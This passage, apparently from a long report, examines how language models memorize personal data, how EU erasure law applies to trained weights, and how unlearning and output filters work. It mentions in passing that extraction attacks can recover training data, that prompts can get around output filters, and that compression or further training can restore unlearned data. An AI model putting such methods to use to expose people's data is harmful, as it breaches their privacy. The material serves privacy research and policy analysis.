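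Other evidence on whether the order of training data matters is mixed. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also found that individual early batches have minimal influence on the final weights, but it discusses a 2023 study in which order made little difference. The OLMo experiment suggests how both results could arise. Training programs often make large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, so a document seen early has a bigger immediate effect, but that effect has more time to fade.

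Banaei and colleagues could measure both effects because they saved the model every 1,000 updates. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 updates raised the log-probability per token by 0.084 at the peak, and about 21% of that gain remained at the end of training. For documents inserted after update 20,000, the peak gain was 0.022, and 82% of it remained. In both cases, the final gain was about 0.018. A test of the finished model alone would have suggested that nothing had faded. With this training schedule, placing Joan's post early would hardly have helped her.

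A model can also start producing information that it seemed to have lost. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on text containing email addresses, and tested them at regular intervals. Models sometimes stopped producing an address and later produced it again. In another 177 cases, the researchers could extract an address only after more training. Later text containing similar names seemed to cause this, because when the researchers removed that text and repeated the training, they could extract only 10 of these addresses.

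The fading of memorized data matters most for retention limits when a developer keeps updating the same model. If the developer trains on a batch of chat logs once and then deletes them, later updates will probably weaken whatever the model memorized, whereas including the logs in every update would reinforce it each time. A limit on reuse could therefore reduce what later versions have memorized from the logs, even though it does not undo the earlier training.

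Fading does not help when a developer trains a new model from scratch on its whole archive. Fading depends on when a post appears during training, and the training program usually mixes old and new pages, so a post from 2016 can appear at the end. In this case, a retention limit protects Joan only if it removes her post from the archive before training starts.

### Removing one person's data can expose someone else's

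Borkar and colleagues also tested how granting deletion requests affects the people whose data remains. They inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and collected every training address that appeared in its answers. Finally, they deleted those addresses from the training data and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on what remained.

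The deleted addresses stopped appearing, but the new model produced others that the first model had not. The researchers deleted these too and repeated the process. The same prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused the model to produce new ones.

Training is partly random, so a retrained model might produce different addresses anyway. To check this, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion produced more new addresses than the models trained without one. The original model was probably already close to producing the new addresses, since they were more predictable to it than addresses that never appeared.

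*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found the same pattern in image classifiers. Removing the records most vulnerable to a privacy attack exposes another layer of records that had previously been safe. The paper warned that unlearning could harm the privacy of other users.

This is a poor reason to refuse Joan's request. Deletion still protects her, and it would be hard to justify keeping her number in the training set to protect strangers. Evidence also suggests that models trained on less personal data leak less of it overall. When Borkar and colleagues trained models on growing numbers of addresses, they extracted 57 from a model trained on half of them and 283 from a model trained on all of them. Adding other people's addresses also made those already in the data up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

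The size of the ripple effect in ordinary web training is unknown. Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses and put some in every passage of a small dataset, so personal data was much denser than in a web crawl. Still, a developer that processes a batch of deletion requests should test the new model for everyone's data, including that of people who didn't request deletion.

### Deleting one of Joan's three copies

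Suppose Joan's post appears once on each of three pages in a training set, and the developer deletes the forum's copy. The table shows estimates of how strongly the next model would memorize the wording of her post, expressed as an equivalent number of exact copies. The estimates assume that memorization is proportional to the number of copies, as in the OLMo experiment, and use the Imperial researchers' values for altered copies.

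| What the other two pages contain | Before deletion | After deletion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her exact words | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Her post with a tenth of the tokens changed | 2.2–2.3 | 1.2–1.3 | 43–45% |
| A paraphrase | 1.3–1.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 60–79% |
| Nothing from her post | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The middle rows are the least certain, because the Imperial researchers always kept the original passage in the training data alongside the altered copies. The table also covers only her wording. If both paraphrases include her name and phone number, the model still has two chances to learn the number, and the Hubble results suggest it might learn the number at least as well from varied wording as from identical copies.

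In Joan's case, both other sites copied her exact words, so the first row applies. Deduplication could make the deletion even less effective. The advertising site mirrors whole threads, so a deduplication program would probably treat its page and the forum's as duplicates and keep only one. If the developer deletes the forum's page first, the program keeps the mirrored one. The long page that quotes her also survives, so the model trains on her post twice whether or not the developer grants her request.

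The number of captures can matter more than the number of sites. If a training set contained forty captures of the forum page and ten of each of the other two, deleting the forum captures would remove two thirds of the copies but leave twenty. In the OLMo experiment, eight copies were enough to detect most papers.

If Joan's post is the only page that contains her number, then once it is deleted, the next model can produce the number only by a lucky guess, although it might still infer her illness. If the post has been copied, the developer would have to search the whole training set for her number and for distinctive sentences, including altered versions, and remove every match to get the same result.

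### No public test on a leading model

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion weights, and the Hubble biographies are synthetic. Nobody else has written about these invented people, so the researchers know exactly how many copies of each biography exist. Information about real people is scattered and appears under several spellings of their names, which makes removal harder to carry out and to check.

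No AI company has published a comparable experiment on a leading model, and outsiders cannot run one without the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what developers had disclosed about the training data of 41 models from 17 families. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and their proportions, while its later reports gave only broader descriptions or categories. Anyone can download the weights of these later models, but doing so does not reveal whose posts were used in training.

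A developer could run the test without training a second model from scratch. The stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated was about 1% as long as the model's main training, which covered 4 trillion tokens. A company could repeat a similar stage with and without the records that real people had asked it to delete, then publish how often each version produced the deleted details. This comparison would miss anything the model had learned earlier, so the company would also need to search its main training set for the same people.

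## Do erasure rights apply to a trained model?

Deleting Joan's post from a developer's training set affects only the models the developer trains afterwards. To remove her data from an existing model, Joan would have to ask the developer to erase it from the weights. The GDPR gives her a right to this erasure only if the weights contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether they can.

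### The argument that models store no personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, concluded in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models do not store personal data. Its argument starts with how a model splits text into tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the weights so that "ller" is a likely continuation of "Mü". The authority regards this as a fact about the German language, not about anyone called Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them.

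The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that this proved storage in the legal sense. Under EU law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. An extraction attack takes expertise and time, and the attacker usually needs the training data to check the results.

On this view, Joan could still demand that a developer erase her post from the training set and that a chatbot's provider stop giving out her number, but she could not make any demands about the weights. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

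The argument from tokens explains why nobody can recover most of the training text, but it fails for text that a model has memorized. A word processor also stores Joan's name as numbers that mean nothing individually. The test is whether someone can get the name back. The argument from effort is also weak, because the 2023 attack on ChatGPT was cheap and models give out many famous people's birth dates without any attack. Someone who obtains a phone number for Joan can check it without the training data by ringing it.

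The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorized and that the prompt works like a key to retrieve them. In its view, whether the model counts as personal data depends on how likely anyone is to use that prompt. The Hamburg authority had rejected a comparison with encryption because no key restores the whole training set, but a prompt that retrieves one person's record is enough to harm that person.

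Other German regulators did not follow Hamburg. In October 2024, Baden-Württemberg's authority told providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The Hamburg authority reportedly gave up its view in 2025, at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training.

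### The EDPB's test

Ireland's regulator had asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of such data. The EDPB (2024) answered in Opinion 28/2024 that it does not, because information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights. National regulators must therefore assess each model separately. They can accept that a model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

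- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they mean to.

The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training set. A model that rarely reproduces phone numbers would still not be anonymous if someone could extract one person's number with reasonable effort.

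Some models cannot count as anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. The EDPB's examples include a model that imitates a particular person's voice. For other models, regulators look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights. Regulators can expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks it was tested against.

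An output filter also leaves the erasure question open. It may make personal data harder to obtain through a chatbot, but someone with direct access to the weights can run the model without the filter.

The developer has to document why it considers its model anonymous. If a regulator cannot confirm this from the documents, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This helps Joan, who doesn't have the training set and can't test a model properly. But the opinion leaves the decision to national regulators, so she may have to complain to one before anybody examines the model.

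### Anonymous for whom?

The Court of Justice has since clarified that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body responsible for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with the writers' names replaced by codes, and kept the key. The court held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way of identifying the writers.

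However, the SRB's duty to inform the writers of any recipients of their comments depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments. It could, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, build on this ruling. Applied to AI, they could mean that a model is personal data for its developer but not for a company that can use it only through a well-protected online service. But under the draft, a company that runs a model on the developer's behalf must treat it as personal data if the developer would have to. And if an organisation is likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data counts as personal for both the organisation and the recipient. *EDPS v SRB* therefore does little to help a developer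 that lets the public download its weights, since the developer cannot know what the recipients are able to extract.

The draft also offers a way to decide whether something a model reveals is about Joan. It compares the model with one trained in the same way on the same data, but without any data about her. If both models support a conclusion about Joan equally well, the conclusion comes from information about people in general. If only the model trained with her data supports it, and using the conclusion could affect her rights and interests, that model contains information that relates to her.

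Joan's phone number is a fairly simple case. *A*(*D′*) can only guess it, so if *A*(*D*) reliably produces the number, it must have learned it from her data. Her illness is harder. A model might infer Crohn's disease from a prompt that describes her diet and drugs, using what it learned from other patients, and *A*(*D′*) could do the same. But if the model draws on years of remarks that Joan posted under her own name, *A*(*D′*) would lack them, because *D′* excludes everything about her, not only the post she wants to delete. The inference would then count as learned from her data, even though she never repeated the diagnosis.

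Few developers would train a leading model twice to answer one request. The EDPB would prefer that developers trace how the model reached its conclusion, which is also difficult. If they can do neither, they can try to show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

A model that passes the anonymity test at its release might fail it two years later without any change to its weights. The EDPB expects AI agents to make it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and recommends that organisations reassess such data periodically.

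### Two copyright rulings on the same question

Courts have considered what weights contain in copyright cases too. Two courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set. The Munich Regional Court held that the weights contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even if the lyrics existed there only as probabilities. The court found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. OpenAI could still appeal the judgment.

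In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because training on the photographs had altered the model's weights but the finished model did not store the images. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court saw outputs that matched nine texts, whereas the London court did not find that Stable Diffusion had memorized the photographs in dispute. Both rulings are consistent with experiments showing that models memorize some works and not others.

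The Munich reasoning would help Joan answer the argument about tokens, since a model breaks song lyrics into tokens too. But she would need similar evidence that the model can reproduce her post. The copyright test is also narrower than the privacy test, because a model that stated her diagnosis in new words might contain no copy of the post yet still contain personal data about her.

### What a developer may do instead of retraining

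The developer of a model that contains personal data has to answer erasure requests about it, but does not always have to remove the data from the weights. France's regulator, CNIL, accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people have rights over models that are not anonymous, and that such models generally include large language models trained on public sources.

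The developer first has to find out whether the model has memorized anything about Joan. It can look for her in the training set, if it still has it, and then test the model with selected prompts. It may also ask her for prompts that reveal her data. If the developer finds nothing in these tests but cannot rule out memorization, CNIL recommends telling her so.

A developer that can show it cannot identify a person in its model may rely on Article 11 of the GDPR, which covers controllers that cannot tell whose data they hold. Graßhoff and colleagues call this a potential "dangerous loophole" because current methods rarely find everything a model has memorized about one person.

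If the developer finds her data, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to her against the cost of removing it. For example, CNIL says a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be erased from a large language model because retraining would cost too much. But if an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, CNIL says its developer must in principle find a solution.

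Joan's case has features of both examples. Her diagnosis is at least as private as an insurance settlement, but the model may be as expensive to retrain as the one in the first example. As a compromise, CNIL lets developers collect requests and deal with them together at the next retraining. The GDPR normally gives developers one month to respond, which they can extend by two months for complex requests. If they cannot retrain in time, they can use an output filter until they do, or for longer if retraining remains disproportionate.

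CNIL prefers filters that apply general rules, such as detecting and masking personal details in any answer, over filters that rely on a list of people who have objected. If a chatbot behaves differently only when asked about one person, that may reveal that the person was in the training set and asked to be removed. A general rule could easily cover phone numbers, but it would be harder to write one for diagnoses without blocking useful answers about public figures' health or medical history.

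There is a good legal argument against so much flexibility. CNIL treats erasure mainly as a consequence of the right to object, which involves weighing the two sides' interests. But Article 17 also requires erasure if the controller processed the data unlawfully, and none of its exceptions mentions cost. If no valid exception allowed the developer to use Joan's health data, she could argue that the expense of retraining is irrelevant. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who think Article 17 can support a request for full retraining.

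In May 2024, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT likewise wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. But a regulator would probably hesitate to make a developer retrain a leading model for one person when a filter would protect her almost as well. CNIL does not regard its position as permanent. If unlearning methods, which try to remove data from a trained model, improve enough, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

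### The draft rules on web scraping

The EDPB tried to address the problem earlier in the process with its draft Guidelines 03/2026, which cover private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI. Consultation on both July drafts ran until 30 October 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI*). No final version of either had appeared by early December.

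Under the draft guidelines, a developer that hires a scraper and tells it what to collect is generally the controller, the party responsible for the data, and the scraper works on its behalf. If the developer uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped, the scraper is not normally responsible for the later training. If the developer and scraper plan the collection and the model together, they may share responsibility. The guidelines leave out organisations that collect data for others and do not intend to train models themselves. This seems to describe Common Crawl, so the draft offers more guidance on a developer that downloads Joan's post from Common Crawl than on Common Crawl itself.

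When a developer relies on legitimate interests, the EDPB counts it against the developer that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a model once it is trained. The developer can improve its case by taking extra measures, and one suggestion is an opt-out list that people can join before it collects any data. Joan could list the name she uses on the forum and ask the developer not to scrape her posts there. She might not have to give reasons, as she would for an Article 21 objection.

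However, the list is optional, and each developer would run its own. As the EDPB describes it, the list would also work site by site, so Joan would have to add the two copying sites as well. The draft also suggests publishing a searchable list of scraped addresses, which would let her check whether any of the three pages was on it.

Health data needs separate treatment because Article 9 generally prohibits its use. A crawler inevitably picks some up, and the EDPB looks to a 2019 ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, for a solution. The Court of Justice held there that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks developers could benefit from similar reasoning if their scraping resembles a search engine's work, if they collect sensitive data only incidentally,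 and if they cannot reliably detect it beforehand. They would also have to act at four stages:

1. Before collection, they define what they need, filter out sensitive data and exclude kinds of site that typically contain it.
2. After collection, they delete sensitive data from the dataset as soon as they identify it, including when a person's request plausibly shows that it is there.
3. During development, they make the model resistant to extraction, test it and add output filters.
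4. After release, they monitor its answers and strengthen the filters if sensitive data appears. In the longer term, they consider unlearning.

If a developer followed these steps, Joan's post should be gone before training, because a patients' forum is an obvious site to exclude. A developer that deliberately scraped the forum could not plausibly call its collection of health data incidental, so the more flexible rule should not apply to it. The steps matter most for the two sites that copied the post, which a filter might not recognise as medical. The developer would then have to delete the post from its dataset at Joan's request, but for a model it had already trained, she would probably get only a filter on the model's output.

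### Does hiding data reduce the intrusion?

Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs criticise this reliance on filters on their blog, Privacy World. They argue that a safeguard should count in a developer's favour if it reduces the intrusion into people's lives, but a filter only keeps the data out of the model's answers and leaves it in the weights. Regulators who gave credit for a filter would therefore be rewarding the developer's effort rather than any benefit to Joan. The lawyers also reject the comparison with search engines, because a search engine can remove a result for one person and anyone can check that it has gone, but a developer cannot do the same for a fact in the weights.

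The best reply is that delisting hides information too. *Google Spain* left the newspaper page online, but delisting still protected the man who complained, because strangers could no longer find the page just by searching his name. If a filter reliably stops a chatbot from giving out Joan's number, it prevents much of the same harm. In addition to filters, the draft asks developers to make the model itself resistant to extraction.

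The reply is right only while the developer controls access to the model and the filter works. Graßhoff and colleagues consider such filters little more than an emergency measure and cite documented ways around them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so the critics are right that a filter on a downloadable model does not give Joan what delisting gives her. The comparison is reasonable for a chatbot that runs only on the developer's servers, if the developer tests the filter regularly and removes Joan's data before training the next model.

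### Who must act once others have the weights

A developer that grants Joan's request may no longer hold the only copy of the model. Its duties then depend on how it shared the weights, as Graßhoff and colleagues explain:

| How the developer offers the model | What it must do after erasing the data | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only as an online service | Update its own copy | The difficulty of removing the data in the first place |
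| To selected companies | Notify each of them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | A company may keep using the old version |
| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform other controllers | The developer does not know who has a copy |

In the second case, CNIL also expects the developer to supply an updated model and, if necessary, to require its customers by contract to use it. In the third, informing everyone is nearly impossible. People had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times by March 2025. Developers could build in an update mechanism like those in ordinary software, but the files are many gigabytes and users could switch the updates off.

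A travel company might download the weights and fine-tune them to answer its customers' questions. It decides why and how to use its version, so if that version contains personal data, the company is probably a controller and Joan can send it a separate erasure request. It would struggle to comply, because it has never seen the original training set and may lack the expertise to test for memorized text. It could switch to the developer's corrected model, but would then have to repeat the fine-tuning. Anyone who had built another model on the travel company's version would face the same task, and Joan would probably not know that either model existed. Someone who runs the model for purely personal purposes has no duties to her, because the GDPR does not cover such use.

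The EDPB's 2024 opinion does not settle how these duties are divided among the companies that develop and deploy a model, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* points out. The EDPB does expect companies to check before deployment whether the developer trained the model lawfully. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* suggests that they also seek contractual protection in case the developer did not. The Hamburg authority's paper took the opposite view, that unlawful training does not affect a later user's right to deploy the model.

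Such checks might discourage companies from using carelessly trained models, but they would not find Joan's number in existing copies. Her request is far more useful if the developer receives it before training and publishing a model, which is when the EDPB's proposed opt-out list would apply.

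## Can a person's data be taken out of a trained model?

Suppose a model's weights already contain Joan's phone number. The developer can train a new model without her post, retrain part of the model if it planned for this, adjust the existing weights, or leave the weights alone and block the number in the model's answers. The cheaper options generally give Joan less certainty that the number is gone.

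### Training a replacement

Retraining from scratch is the benchmark for the other methods because it guarantees that the removed text has no influence on the new model. But the model may still infer what was in that text. In *Technologist Roundtable*, Gray and Smith (2025) report an example from a discussion between academics and regulators. If a model is given the facts that Lucy will be at John's house on Saturday and where John lives, it can work out where Lucy will be, even though her location isn't written in any one sentence.

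Retraining a leading model is very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch's data up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. These figures exclude the experiments that led to each run, which usually cost far more but which a developer would not need to repeat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models.

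No developer will spend $490 million on a training run to remove one phone number. If it collected a million people's requests and handled them in the same run, the cost would be $490 per person. If it was going to train a new model anyway, the requests would add only the cost of finding and removing the records.

### Planning for deletion with SISA

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to get the same guarantee with less retraining. Their method is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

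1. The developer splits the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models never exchange information.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the model's weights before each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, every model makes a prediction and the majority wins.

Suppose a million records are split into ten shards of 100,000, each with four slices of 25,000. Each shard has its own model, which trains on one slice, then two, then three, then all four. If every step makes the same number of passes through its data, and the first step counts as one unit of work, training takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units per shard, or 100 in total.

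If Joan's record is in the third slice of a shard, the developer goes back to the weights it saved before adding that slice. It then repeats the last two steps without her record, which takes 3 + 4 = 7 units, or 7% of the original work. The figure would be 4% for a record in the last slice and 10% for one in the first.

Sharding saves less retraining when the developer handles many requests together. Thirty requests spread at random would affect 9.6 of the ten shards on average, so the developer would have to retrain almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once requests outnumber shards by about three to one. Joan's three copies could also be in three different shards, all of which would need retraining.

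In tests with 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests and lost 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points, but SISA cannot remove the influence of data used in that earlier training.

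Developers seldom use SISA for large language models, for several reasons. Each shard's model learns from only a fraction of the text, and language models need a great deal of it. A majority vote works well for choosing between "cat" and "dog" but is awkward for writing a paragraph, and the company would have to run every model for every answer. With 20 shards and 50 slices, it would also have to store about 1,000 sets of weights. Developers also have to choose SISA before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply such a method afterwards to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

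### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights to imitate the result of retraining. The developer needs a "forget set", such as Joan's post, and usually a "retain set" of other text that the model should still handle well. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a general objective that covers most of these methods. In a common version, the program adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

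*J* = −*a* × (loss on the forget set) + *b* × (loss on the retain set) + *c* × (distance from the original weights)

The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, which ordinary training reduces. Making *J* smaller raises the loss on Joan's post and keeps it low on everything else. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* weight the terms, and many methods leave out the last term.

The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, because −log *p* keeps growing as the probability *p* approaches zero. The program can therefore keep reducing *J* by making Joan's post ever less likely, long after the model has stopped reproducing it, and this can damage the model's other abilities. A method called NPO reduces this problem by giving a passage less weight as its probability falls below the original model's. Another method, RMU, pushes the internal signals that the forget set produces in the model towards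 a fixed random pattern, while keeping those for the retain set close to the original.

The balance between forgetting some data and retaining the rest matters as much as the choice of unlearning method. In tests of negative preference optimization (NPO), giving more weight to the retain set, the data the model should keep, at first improved both forgetting and general performance, but beyond a certain point the model forgot less of the data it was meant to forget.

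Choosing the retain set is difficult in Joan's case. The model may get worse at discussing Crohn's disease if the set contains no posts about it, but the model will learn her number again if the set contains another copy of her post.

### How researchers test forgetting

The best-known tests use material that researchers can control. TOFU, published in 2024, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, use an unlearning method to remove up to a tenth of the authors, and compare the result with a model trained only on the others. MUSE uses books and news articles. It checks whether the model can still recite the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether a membership test can detect that the text was in the training data.

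Newer benchmarks are closer to real requests. Xu and colleagues list one that uses Wikipedia biographies, one in which the documents to forget share information with documents to keep, and one in which requests arrive in a stream. The last two fit Joan's situation, since other pages quote her post and a company would receive many requests over the years.

The choice of measurements can change which method looks best. OpenUnlearning, a project that compares methods under the same conditions, found that one called GradDiff suppressed the target strongly but left the model noticeably different from a retrained one. That difference lowered GradDiff's privacy score, so it ranked higher when privacy was left out of the overall score. Too much suppression can itself harm privacy, because if a model assigns Joan's number a far lower probability than any random number, someone who compares the probabilities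 could find hers.

### Forgotten data can come back

Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Many people run models in compressed form to save memory. This compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, often 16, so that each weight takes four bits to store. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that reported recovering up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten material after four-bit compression, and *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery above 80% in some settings.

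This happens because unlearning usually changes each weight very little. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, *Forgetting That Sticks* puts the typical change at around 0.000001, while the rounded values are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between these values, only about one in 840 will round to a different value than it would have without unlearning.

A user who downloads a corrected model and compresses it to fit on a laptop could restore Joan's number by accident. A developer that tested only the full-size version would not notice.

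In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on another Llama model with 8 billion weights. Eight-bit compression did no harm, but four-bit compression restored forgotten content, and it restored more on harder datasets. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. When the researchers adjusted a method until it resisted compression, the model's accuracy collapsed on the material it was supposed to keep.

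Later results are more encouraging. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method, MASC, on both parts of MUSE. The scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean that less of the forgotten material remains:

| Test | Before compression | After four-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting the news articles | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Answering questions about the news articles | 19.4 | 28.8 |
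| Reciting the books | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answering questions about the books | 30.9 | 25.5 |

MASC almost eliminated recitation, even after compression. The question scores are harder to interpret because a model never trained on the texts would still get some answers right from general knowledge. But the nine-point rise for news suggests that some facts came back even though the wording mostly did not, and Joan cares more about the facts.

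*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports forgetting that survives compression much better, with comparable general performance. It attributes the failure to forgetting that depends on very precise weight values, which a little rounding can undo, and looks for solutions that tolerate small errors. *Forgetting That Sticks* finds the few parts of the model that produce a particular fact and changes them by at least enough to survive rounding. These results suggest that Khan and Sohel's conclusion reflects a limit of the methods they tested rather than of unlearning in general. But MUSE measures the removal of whole books and articles, so results on it may not hold for a phone number that appears a few times among trillions of words.

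Brief further training can also bring data back. A company that fine-tunes the model on similar text may strengthen what unlearning had only weakened, much as later training brought back email addresses in experiments by Borkar and colleagues. Some unlearning methods are designed to resist this. LAU repeatedly searches for changes to the model's internal signals that recover the unlearned information, then trains the model to resist them. PISCES edits the directions in the weights associated with a concept, and in tests on Google's Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 it resisted relearning better than the methods it was compared with. A model that resists one kind of recovery may not resist others, so Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after every update.

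Unlearning can also have side effects. According to Gray and Smith, removing knowledge about biological weapons may make a model worse at other science topics, or even at writing essays. The benchmark built on Wikipedia biographies tests whether a model invents facts about a person after unlearning the real ones. That would be bad for Joan, because the model would replace her real diagnosis with a false one.

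When a developer releases a corrected model, people who still have the old version can compare the two, and the differences may reveal what the developer removed. A company that publishes its weights would do better to combine many removal requests in one update, so that the changes do not point to a single person.

Changing the weights also doesn't remove copies from other parts of a chatbot. Many products keep a memory of past conversations, often with summaries. Xu and colleagues describe a test in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories and then deleted them. Deleting only the original entries left a leakage score of 0.20 in one model, because the summaries still contained some of the secrets. Rewriting the summaries reduced the score to 0.11, and deleting everything derived from the entries reduced it to zero. If someone had pasted Joan's post into such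 a chatbot, its developer would have to check the summaries too.

### What companies do with requests

Gray and Smith report that, as of July 2025, developers did not routinely retrain models in response to requests or use approximate unlearning. Most instead filtered either the model's answers or users' questions before they reached the model. Companies can also add hidden instructions to the conversation or train the model to refuse certain questions. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but it is meant to stop the model from answering, not to remove the information.

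According to *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, a report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, developers argued that retraining was impractical and that filters should handle erasure. Civil society groups replied that users can get around filters with carefully written prompts, and that developers should retrain unlawful models. The ICO warned that filters may not be enough because they do not remove data from the model, and said that organisations need a way to handle requests about the model itself if it contains personal data. But it did not prescribe retraining or any other method, and it complained that the industry had provided no clear evidence of measures that work.

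Filters also create a retention problem, because the company has to keep a record of Joan's number to block it. It could store only a hash, as the developers of Apertus plan to do. But there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so someone with a published list of simple hashes could compute the hash of each number until one matched. The general masking rules that CNIL prefers would not require such a list.

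A filter that blocks names can be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer if it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and removed the block. ChatGPT also refused to write several other names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name protects one person from false statements but also affects everyone who shares the name. If OpenAI blocked "Joan Pell", ChatGPT could not discuss a novelist with that name, but it might still answer a question about "the woman from the Crohn's forum".

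The main companies accept requests through online forms. OpenAI introduced one in 2023, and Google and Meta have their own. On their forms, OpenAI and Meta have asked for examples of the model revealing the data, so Joan faces the same difficulty as with Anthropic's procedure.

A person's deletion request can take full effect when the developer next trains a model from scratch. When OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which did not start from an older model's weights, it had an opportunity to leave out the data of everyone who had asked. A developer that trains on text written by earlier models, as OpenAI did, would have to apply its deletion list to that text as well as to its web crawls.

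Experts at the roundtable doubted that companies would save up deletion requests and apply them at the next scheduled retraining, because removing large amounts of text might make the model worse and some developers may start to update old models instead of training new ones. The worry about quality is reasonable when whole subjects are removed, but not when individuals' data is, since even a million forum posts would be a tiny part of a modern training set. The move to updating old models is a more serious problem, because if a developer builds each version on the weights of the previous one, Joan may wait indefinitely for a model trained from scratch.

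### Is unlearning really deletion?

Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot do what people expect of deletion, and they doubt it will ever deliver full legal compliance. Their main point is that "unlearning" covers two different aims. One is removal, so that certain data has no influence on the model's weights, and the other is suppression, so that certain information does not appear in its answers.

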